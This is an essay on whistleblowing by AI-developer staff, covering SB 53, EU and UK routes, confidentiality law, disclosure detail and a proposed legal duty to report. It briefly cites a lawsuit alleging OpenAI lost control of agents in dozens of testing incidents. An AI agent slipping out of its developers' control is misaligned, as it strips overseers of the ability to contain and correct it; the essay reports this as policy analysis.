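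OpenAI fired three safety researchers and says it found a breach of trust beyond what they described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company also says it didn't fire them for raising concerns. Outsiders can't judge these claims without knowing what the researchers shared. SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients to whom disclosures are protected, so an employee should get written permission that states what she may tell evaluators.

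### Government offices

LawAI doubts that California's Attorney General has a clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, but the office may have broader powers. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, and it need not breach an AI statute. If the court accepts this claim, the Attorney General might be able to act on a danger that breaks no safety framework. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

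The case also shows what investigators can learn. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI then acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the complaint calls the company's safety promises deceptive. The evaluator would show the same office a similar gap between a public promise and an internal record. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

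But the Attorney General acts more slowly than a board. Four months passed between the attack and the lawsuit, and a court order will take longer. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the 53 or so undisclosed incidents counted once against each defendant, the penalty would be about $265,000. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the money.

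Insiders may also doubt that officials would understand them. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people answered. The Attorney General's office had by then announced that it was hiring an AI expert.

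The EU AI Office is better equipped to receive a technical report. The European Commission's tool lets an insider attach documents, write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving her name. It is open to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to eucrim. Because the office can ask for more, she can begin with a short report and hold back sensitive details until the office explains why it needs them.

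Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, restrict or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (or €15 million, if higher). Its power over a model kept inside a San Francisco laboratory is much less certain.

The SEC has strong powers over companies that mislead investors, but it can't order anyone to add a safeguard to a model, so it works best as an additional recipient. An employee can report to it anonymously, and can still claim an award if a lawyer submits the report for her.

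The people who would best understand the test probably work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Both test models in cooperation with developers, but neither can order a company to restrict a model, and neither seems to have a dedicated channel for company insiders. It is unclear whether the US centre is a "federal authority" under SB 53, so an employee would do better to report to the Attorney General's office and suggest that it consult the centre.

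The police are the right recipient when a particular person may be about to hurt someone. They are less suited to a report that a model *could* help an attacker, since they would have no suspect and perhaps no crime to investigate. If someone has stolen the model or a customer is using it to plan an attack, the employee should contact the police without waiting for the board.

### Legislators, journalists and the public

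After OpenAI fired the three researchers, Democratic congressman Greg Casar said he would send the company "a demand for transparency", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The company can decline to answer one member's letter, but a committee can compel documents and testimony. Committee members may make public what they learn, so an employee should agree on confidentiality with the committee's staff before she describes the model, and check whether the law protects her for speaking to them.

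A journalist has no such powers but can reach every regulator at once. In August 2025, the press published an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and a Senate investigation began.

Confidential reports to regulators can work too. AIWI says that safety reports to US regulators contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. It appears to be describing the case of Lukasz Krupski, a former Tesla employee. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but was still unemployed when AIWI wrote about him.

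Some insiders publish their views without revealing confidential facts. After leaving OpenAI, where he led safety transparency work, David Robinson criticised its reactive approach to safety in an essay (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). While still at OpenAI, Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak posted that he was happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with the company (AFP, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). OpenAI said it fired them over how they handled information, which they dispute. The case suggests that publishing an opinion and sharing an internal record carry different legal risks, even if an employer objects to both.

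### What confidentiality agreements can't forbid

A developer's confidentiality agreement may cover almost everything an employee learns at work. If she breaks it, the company can dismiss her, sue for damages or ask a court to stop further disclosures. US law limits these powers, mainly when she speaks to the government.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) gives whistleblowers immunity from claims under federal and state trade secret law. They are protected only if they disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or if they include it in a court filing under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality contracts. If they don't, they can't recover punitive damages or lawyers' fees from the employee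 under the federal statute.

The immunity has several gaps:

- It requires a suspected violation of law, so danger alone isn't enough. The evaluator can point to the missing safeguard, which breaks the framework and therefore SB 53.
- It covers American officials. If she sends a trade secret to the EU AI Office from San Francisco, she can't rely on it.
- It applies to trade secret claims, and the company might still sue her for breach of contract. SB 53 helps here, because a developer can't use a contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected report.
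- It protects disclosure, but not necessarily copying. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company employee had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court refused to dismiss the company's claim at the outset, because it didn't yet know what the documents contained or how he planned to use them.

SEC Rule 21F-17 bars companies from using confidentiality agreements, or threats to enforce them, to block reports to the SEC. An agreement's wording can break the rule even if it stops nobody from reporting. In 2015 KBR, an engineering company, agreed to pay $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody whom the warning had stopped from coming forward. The rule doesn't cover reports to a newspaper, the AI Office or California's Attorney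 General.

Outside testers have less protection than employees. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Ganz and Koch warn that such agreements can also stop testers from reporting a danger to the developer's board or a regulator, because legislators removed testers' protection from SB 53 at the last minute. The trade secret immunity helps a tester who reports a suspected violation to an American official, but it doesn't prevent the firm from losing its contract.

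### How much detail to give

The evaluator can report a dangerous capability without explaining how to use it. She can say that a named model, tested on a given date, gave people with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon. An official can open an inquiry on that basis without knowing which organism the test involved, what she asked or what the model answered.

A sceptical official may want proof. The employee can provide much of it by describing the evidence instead of attaching it, giving the title and date of the test report, where the company keeps it, and who has read it. An office with legal powers can then demand the document and arrange secure storage. She also avoids copying files, since copying them could give the company a reason to dismiss her. If she fears that someone will delete the evidence, she should report sooner and ask the office to order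 the company to preserve it.

Her report should include the weaknesses of her test. In the earlier example, only 18 of 34 alarms were real, or about 53%. An official who learns this later from the company may trust her less, even if the danger is serious.

Rivals and thieves can learn something from even a short statement if it becomes public. When speaking to a journalist, she could leave out the capability and say only that the company is using an unreleased model without a safeguard its published rules require. This is harder to turn into a headline, but the company is accountable for the missing safeguard.

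Some material needs more care than a test result.

An employee who discloses a safety concern should never copy model weights. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without the company's safeguards, and nobody can reliably get a copy back. A regulator who needs to test the model can do so on the company's systems.

An employee who wants to show a pattern can describe users' conversations without names or identifying details. But if a user is threatening to kill someone, the police need to know who that user is. US privacy law lets communications providers give users' messages to the government in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The permission is the company's, so an employee who calls the police on her own may have a strong moral reason to do so but can't assume that the law covers her.

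An employee may give classified material only to someone with the clearance and authority to receive it, such as the inspector general of the government agency concerned. Reporting it to a state office or a newspaper could be a crime. In the United States, information about nuclear weapon design can be classified even if a private company produced it, so a model's answers could be classified too. In Britain, whistleblower law doesn't protect a disclosure if making it is an offence.

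### The evaluator's case in California

Suppose the evaluator works in San Francisco. She finishes her test on 7 September 2026 and sends her department head a written report that day. As in the earlier example, the company's published framework bars general staff from using a model that has passed the biological weapons threshold unless a particular safeguard is in place.

The employee is her employer's agent, so she has a duty to report the finding to the company. She should save a copy of its public framework, since the company can change it. SB 53 already protects her from retaliation because she is a covered employee with reasonable cause for concern.

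By 28 September she has had no reply, and she should see a lawyer before doing anything else. AIWI advises insiders to see one even before they first raise a concern internally. She then writes to the head of department again, asking him to suspend the engineers' access while he decides, and submits the same report through the company's SB 53 channel. If he may never have seen her first message, her duty to inform the company probably requires this second attempt.

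She should also ask for a different test. If its error rates were the same as those of her test but its errors were independent, it would confirm about 16.2 of the 18 real alarms and about 3.2 of the 16 false ones. A second alarm would raise the chance of a real danger from 53% to about 84%, while a clear result would lower it to about 12%. She would learn much less from repeating her own test, because the same errors would probably recur.

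She doesn't have to settle this before raising the contradiction with the framework. If the rule applies whenever a test result crosses the threshold, the company is breaking it even if the result is a false alarm. If the rule applies only once the company has confirmed the result, her case is weaker and she should say so.

On 5 October, still without an answer, she writes to the board's safety committee. She needs only one page to give the result and its error rate, the text of the rule, the missing safeguard, and the dates of her earlier messages. She asks the directors to suspend access within two days and to decide within a week whether to order another test. No statute sets these deadlines, which are short because suspending access costs the company little and a mistake could be deadly. The law protects this report too, but it probably doesn't require her to report above her manager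 unless she suspects that he is keeping the result from the company.

If the directors suspend access and order a test, she should wait for the result, because the danger is then much smaller. If they show her a working safeguard she didn't know about, she may have nothing left to report.

If she still has no answer on 12 October, she should go to the Attorney General. The company can't use a contract to stop her, and she has legal protection, but no law requires her to go. She may well have a moral duty to go if reporting is part of her job, or if Davis's view of complicity is right. Her report should begin with the company's violation of its framework, because the Attorney General can clearly enforce the framework, and then describe the danger. LawAI warns that the state's reporting channels aren't required to keep her identity confidential, so she should ask how the office will handle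 her name. If the company has told investors that it follows the framework, she can also report that to the SEC.

California law would have let her go to the Attorney General on the first day. The five weeks give her time to find out whether she is wrong, and give the people who can act fastest a chance to do so. If she had learned on 9 September that someone had stolen the model, she should have skipped most of these steps.

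If the Attorney General doesn't act, the employee can try a federal authority. After that, she would have to make her own moral judgment about whether to go to the press, and SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she did.

### The same case in Paris and London

If she works in Paris, she can go to the AI Office at any point without waiting for the company's reply. French law is also broader than the EU Directive, because it protects reports of a threat to the public interest even if nobody has broken a rule. She therefore doesn't need to prove that the framework or the AI Act covers a model that only staff use.

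If she goes to an authority on 12 October and it takes no appropriate action, she is protected if she goes public from around 12 January 2027, or from April in a justified case. She should consider telling a French authority as well as the AI Office, because the Directive sets this deadline for national authorities. French whistleblower law lets her report and protects her throughout, but it doesn't itself oblige her to report outside the company.

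In London, the danger alone is enough to justify a disclosure, and the broken framework is supporting evidence. The Health and Safety Executive is probably the best official recipient, since it can order people to stop work that risks serious injury and already regulates laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It knows far less about AI models than the AI Security Institute, but the institute isn't a prescribed person. She could report to the Executive first and suggest that it ask the institute for help. If she contacts the institute herself, she must meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures. As in Paris, the law permits and protects her disclosure but imposes no general duty to tell an authority.

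### Whether to go public early

The strongest argument for going public early is that people can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, and every confidential route depends on an institution that may be slow, weak or too close to the company. An authority that takes three months to reply can't help if the company plans to release a dangerous model on Friday. Publicity also makes a concern harder to suppress. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that events are moving too fast to wait for governments every time, and that public pressure works partly because companies fear losing staff who conclude that the company is in the wrong.

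The strongest argument against public disclosure is that nobody can undo it. The evaluator's alarm has a 47% chance of being false, and if it is real, she has told thieves which company to attack. She may also push rivals to build the same thing faster. Since many colleagues hold the same information, the decision may fall to whoever is most alarmed, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. In California she would also give up SB 53's protection, and if she lost her job, she could no longer monitor the model.

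The risk of waiting depends on what could happen in the meantime. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that someone steals or misuses the model. Waiting two weeks for the board and the Attorney General adds about half a percentage point of risk, which is reasonable to accept in order to find out whether the concern is justified. But if the company is about to release the model, an employee who waits two weeks could lose her only chance to prevent the harm.

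The evaluator shouldn't go to a newspaper on 28 September, because the directors and the authorities haven't yet had a chance to act and her company isn't planning a release. That changes if a release is imminent and nobody with power to stop it will respond in time. Even then, she should tell the public about the broken promise and the missing safeguard, but share the test itself only with people who can check it safely.

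## Should employees of AI developers have a legal duty to report?

An evaluator in San Francisco, Paris or London may report a test result to an authority, but no general law requires her to. A legislature could change that by penalising failure to report. It would have to decide whom to penalise, because a duty that a company with a large legal department could easily meet might be very harsh on a junior engineer.

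### Four possible duties

The duty could fall on the developer, on an officer the developer names, on outside evaluators, or on every employee who knows of a danger.

| Who has the duty | Who is liable for silence | What triggers the duty | Whether an internal report is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | Its staff obtain information that reasonably indicates a serious danger, even if nobody has been hurt | No, it must notify an authority |
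| A named officer | The officer personally, and the company if it appoints nobody | The officer receives such information or deliberately avoids it | No, telling the chief executive doesn't end the duty |
| Outside evaluators | The testing organisation, not its individual staff | It finds a serious danger that the developer hasn't dealt with by a deadline | Only if the developer proves that it has notified the authority |
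| Every employee with relevant knowledge | The individual employee | She knows of a serious danger or has good grounds to suspect one | Yes, if the law provides a proper internal channel |

Bills in Congress put the duty mainly on the company. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the House in 2026. According to the press release on Capitol Releases, developers of the models it covers would have seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department. They would also have to report some capabilities, such as those that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, even if no attack had occurred. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach, and the draft that preceded it would have required developers to report any potential hazard that a licensed outside auditor found, according to the Washington Examiner's *The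 pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

A law of this kind has to specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If only the directors' knowledge counts, the evaluator's company has no duty while her report has reached only the department head. If any responsible employee's knowledge counts, as it does under EPA's guidance on chemicals, the company has a strong reason to make sure reports reach someone who can act on them.

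British law on money laundering shows how a duty on a named officer can work. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank employee who suspects that a customer is laundering money must tell either the bank's nominated officer or the National Crime Agency. An officer who receives such a report must inform the agency if he has reasonable grounds for suspicion. Both the employee and the officer can go to prison for failing to report. An AI developer's officer would need direct access to the board and to test results, or the company could keep him ignorant and blame him later.

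Outside evaluators might welcome a legal duty to report, because it would override the confidentiality agreements that can now keep them from warning a regulator. But, as with audits, the duty would work only if outside testing were compulsory.

A duty on every employee raises the hardest questions. It would most obviously apply to SB 53's covered employees, but the definition is unclear. This is a bigger problem for a duty than for a permission, because an employee who isn't sure she is covered can choose not to use a permission, but she may break the law without knowing if she is under a duty.

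Some employees would also have to report their own wrongdoing. Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 and found that between 20% and 33% had been complicit. A US law that forced such people to report could conflict with their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, unless it also gave them immunity.

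### What reformers have asked for

No prominent legislator, researcher or campaign group appears to have proposed a general legal duty for AI developers' staff to report safety concerns. Most reformers want to protect people who choose to report. In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons tried to attach protections much like those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to the annual defence bill, as Sayidali and colleagues describe. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend protections, reporting channels, remedies and expert agencies, but do not recommend a duty to report.

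In their earlier essay on SB 53, Ganz and Koch complain that the Act already leaves employees, not developers, with the burden of reporting a specific danger before it causes harm. They want the state to use its power over the content of risk assessments to make developers report more.

Others propose something closer to a duty, but without legal force. Van Loo (2026), in *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, suggests that society should see private employees as having a duty to the public as well as to shareholders. He also wants more confidential ways for them to reach regulators. A commentator quoted by the technology journalist Thibodeau would like the tech industry to adopt professional ethics standards like those of engineers, lawyers and doctors.

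### Whether a duty makes people report

In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) asked more than 2,000 employees to imagine discovering fraud by their employer, and varied whether the law offered protection or a reward, imposed a duty to report, or fined people for silence. The law made little difference to people who already felt strongly that they should report. People with less inner motivation were most willing to report when the reward or fine was high. In some cases a reward made people less willing to report, perhaps because they dislike feeling that they are informing on colleagues for money.

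People may not do what they predict in a survey, and the participants predicted that they would report more often than others would. For AI developers, the result suggests that a duty would have little effect on the most worried employees, but might persuade those who think the danger is probably real but would rather not get involved to report it.

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing: Incentives and situational determinants*, tested whistleblowing with small amounts of real money. They put 505 people into groups of five and gave each person 100 points, worth five euro cents apiece. One member could take a deal that gave himself and a second member 20 extra points but cost a third member 40. Three members saw his choice and could pay six points to tell the fifth, who could punish him.

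Without any incentive, 33% of the witnesses were willing to tell. When the instructions said they were required to, 55% were willing. A reward raised the figure to 77% at 10 points and 89% at 50 points. Fines for silence worked best, raising it to 91% at 10 points and 94% at 50 points.

Employees who own shares in an AI developer resemble the witnesses who gained from the deal. Of those witnesses, 12% would tell without an incentive, 47% would if the rules required it, and 87% would if they faced the small fine. These percentages are rough because each comes from 17 people or fewer.

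Fines would be less effective in workplaces than they were in the laboratory, where witnesses knew exactly what had happened and a witness whose decision counted couldn't hide her silence. A regulator unaware of a danger usually doesn't know who kept quiet about it. Schmolke and Utikal therefore think that rewards may work better than fines in practice.

An example with made-up probabilities shows why it would be hard to enforce a duty to report through fines alone. Median total pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures cited in Ganz and Koch's guide. Suppose reporting brings a 20% chance of losing a year's pay, an expected loss of about $111,000. If the authorities catch only 2% of employees who stay silent, the fine would have to exceed $5.5 million to outweigh that loss. No sensible legislature would fine a junior engineer that much. A duty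 on employees would therefore have to rely mostly on their willingness to follow a rule, and on protection that reduces what they stand to lose by reporting.

### What a duty does to accuracy

Some evidence on legal duties to report comes from Western Australia, where doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police have had to report suspected child sexual abuse since January 2009. *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification of child sexual abuse* (Mathews, Lee and Norman, 2016) compared the three years before the change with the four years after it. Average annual reports from these professions rose from 662 to 2,448, investigations from 451 to 1,363, and investigations that confirmed abuse from 160 to 327.

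Authorities identified twice as many abused children, but the share of reports that led to a confirmed case fell from 24% to 13%. There were about 1,790 more reports a year and 167 more confirmed cases, or roughly one extra confirmed case for every eleven extra reports. An unconfirmed report isn't necessarily false, because abuse can be hard to prove. The share of reports that the authorities investigated fell at first and later recovered, which suggests they needed time to adapt. The comparison can't rule out other causes, such as greater public awareness of abuse.

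Like laws on reporting child abuse, a law requiring AI employees to report might in its first years bring more real warnings, more false ones and an overloaded office. But child protection workers know what abuse is and have long experience of investigating it, whereas specialists still disagree about how to tell whether a model is dangerous. There would probably be far fewer reports, though, since only a few companies train the most capable models.

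More reports don't always make wrongdoing easier to detect. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehaviour, but not to the improvements in detection and deterrence that the paper's theory predicted, partly because of unfounded and less informative reports. The experiment did not test a duty to report, but a duty could cause the same problem if people report doubtful cases to avoid a penalty.

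### Who exposes problems now

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 large frauds at US companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than either auditors or the SEC. In healthcare, where a person who exposes fraud against the government can often claim part of the money it recovers, employees exposed about 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that financial rewards make employees more likely to report fraud.

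Rewards for fraud whistleblowers don't transfer well to AI safety. The government can share the money it recovers from a fraud with the person who reported it, but a dangerous test result may involve no money to recover. If California paid whistleblowers up to 30% of SB 53's $1 million maximum fine, an Anthropic engineer with median pay could receive at most about half a year's pay per violation. Fraud studies also count only exposed frauds, so they can't show how many employees knew and said nothing.

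Internal reports might make outside ones less necessary. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. More than half concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and lower costs from both.

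*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of Stubben and Welch's study. Companies whose use of internal reporting systems was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Managers who read the reports may have fixed problems early, or well-run companies may have both busier reporting systems and fewer lawsuits. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety, because nobody sues over a danger that only the company's staff know about. The study supports making internal channels work, but gives no evidence that the law should compel people to use them.

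### The case for a duty

A duty would make an employee who reports look less disloyal, because she could say, as a British auditor can, that she had no choice. Opponents reply that colleagues may resent her anyway, and that a duty could weaken her legal protection. According to Ganz and Koch's guide, employers in some US states can argue that an employee who raises a concern as part of her job isn't a whistleblower. A law that makes reporting part of everyone's job would strengthen this argument. Supporters can respond by proposing a clause that protects every report the law requires.

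The duty could also cover dangers that break no law. A law that only permits reporting can cover them too, as New York's whistleblower law does, so opponents of a duty have a good reply. But employees may not report just because they are permitted to. None of the OpenAI employees who wanted to warn the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting is known to have done so. A duty to report only internally would not have changed this, since they had already argued for a referral inside the company. A duty on the company to report to the police might have led to a warning, depending on its threshold.

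Supporters also argue that the public shouldn't have to depend on unusually brave people. Of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. A legal duty could persuade conscientious people who aren't especially brave to report. Suppose five colleagues know of a danger and decide independently whether to report it. If each has a 33% chance of reporting, as in Schmolke and Utikal's experiment without incentives, all five stay silent about 14% of the time. At 55%, the rate when the rules required a report, all five stay silent about 2% of the time. Real colleagues influence each other, so the benefit would be smaller.

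One objection to a legal duty is that it adds a penalty for silence without removing the danger of speaking. An employee on a work visa, for example, may lose her right to stay in the country if her company dismisses her. Ganz and Koch propose temporary lawful residence for such employees, explicit compensation for lost shares, and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. Without protections like these, it is hard to justify penalising an employee for staying silent.

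### The case against

Opponents doubt that the law could define a reportable danger clearly enough to punish anyone for not reporting it. Two honest evaluators could read the same result and disagree about whether it shows a "foreseeable and material" risk. A legislature could reduce the problem by tying the duty to a test result instead of a prediction. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would set reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. However, developers would have an interest in setting the thresholds high, and a precise test may miss a danger that nobody expected.

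People who fear a penalty for not reporting may report almost anything. British banks and other businesses send the National Crime Agency more than 800,000 reports of suspicious activity a year, many of them partly for self-protection. AI companies would produce far fewer, but even 300 poor reports a year could overwhelm an office with a handful of specialists. Supporters of a duty can reply that the law could make the company sort the reports first and could excuse honest mistakes. The law would still need to penalise a company that used sorting to suppress reports.

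A duty to report may also make employees less candid in writing. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see an internal reporting system as a liability because a court can demand its records. An evaluator who knows that the word "dangerous" triggers a legal deadline might write "warrants further study" instead, perhaps at her manager's suggestion. A company could also stop running tests that might produce reportable results. Supporters can address the wording problem by making the duty depend on what employees know rather than the words they use. To prevent companies from skipping tests, the law would also have to require them.

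Junior staff could take the blame for their superiors. After a disaster, a company might claim that an evaluator never reported properly, and a prosecutor might find her easier to convict than a director who says he was never told. This is a strong objection to making each employee responsible until an authority has the information. It is much weaker if one internal report ends her duty and she gets a receipt.

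Finally, the office that receives the reports may be unable to act on them. LawAI criticizes SB 53 on this ground, and federal law might not do better. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a forum post, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the position of the official who would handle most of its implementation. That official would have 180 days to establish the required regulations and other arrangements. Ganz and Koch's essay offers a partial reply, that SB 53 may force California to build the expertise it lacks. It is reasonable to make a company send reports to an office that is still learning, but harder to justify asking an employee to risk her career for a report nobody can use.

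### A combined duty

The evidence doesn't justify making every employee report to the government. A narrower law could make the employee responsible for telling the company and the company responsible for telling an authority. It could work as follows:

1. An employee whose job includes testing, monitoring or securing models must report a serious danger to a named officer within two working days. She gets a dated receipt, and her legal duty ends.
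2. The company must answer her in writing, with reasons, within 14 days of her report.
3. If the danger stands after 14 days, the officer must notify an authority within three days. An unanswered report counts as a danger that stands.
4. The employee may go to the authority herself at any time, with full protection, but doesn't have to.

Suppose the evaluator finishes her test on Monday 7 September 2026 and reports the result to the officer the next day. The company must answer by 22 September. If it doesn't, the officer must notify the authority by 25 September. Under current law, she could still be waiting on 28 September. The officer can't defend himself by saying that a committee is still considering it. Her receipt proves when he found out.

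The case is harder if the company does answer. Suppose it has run a second, independent test like the one described earlier and found no danger, which leaves about a 12% chance that the danger is real. If the duty to report applies only when the danger is more likely real than not, the officer can close the case. If the duty applies until the company has fixed the danger or good evidence has practically ruled it out, he must notify the authority and attach both tests.

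The stricter rule, which requires a report for each alarm, is better when the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands. In the earlier example of 100 models, it would send the authority 16 false alarms. Requiring a second positive test would cut that to about three, but the authority would not learn of about two dangerous models that the first test had caught. Learning about those two is worth reading 13 more false alarms. If the danger could cause only minor injuries, requiring the second test would make more sense.

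Fourteen days is too long if the company is about to release the model or someone has stolen it. In such emergencies, the officer should have to notify the authority within 24 hours, even if the tests are incomplete.

The officer's position is the weakest part of the design, because he may have to report the company that pays him. The law could forbid the company to dismiss him without the board's approval and require it to tell the authority why he left. It could also let the authority inspect the written answers, so a company that rejects every concern would have to explain each rejection. An outside firm that had done the test could send its finding to the same officer. The firm would have to notify the authority itself if it hadn't received a copy of the officer's notice by 25 September, much as an auditor must under Section 10A.

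This law would impose no duty on an employee who thinks only that her company is moving too fast, because she has no specific danger to report. She could still raise the concern, and the company would be free to disagree.

The authority would also need the power to suspend use of the model while it checks the evidence. If it could only file the officer's notice, the engineers could still be using the model on 26 September.
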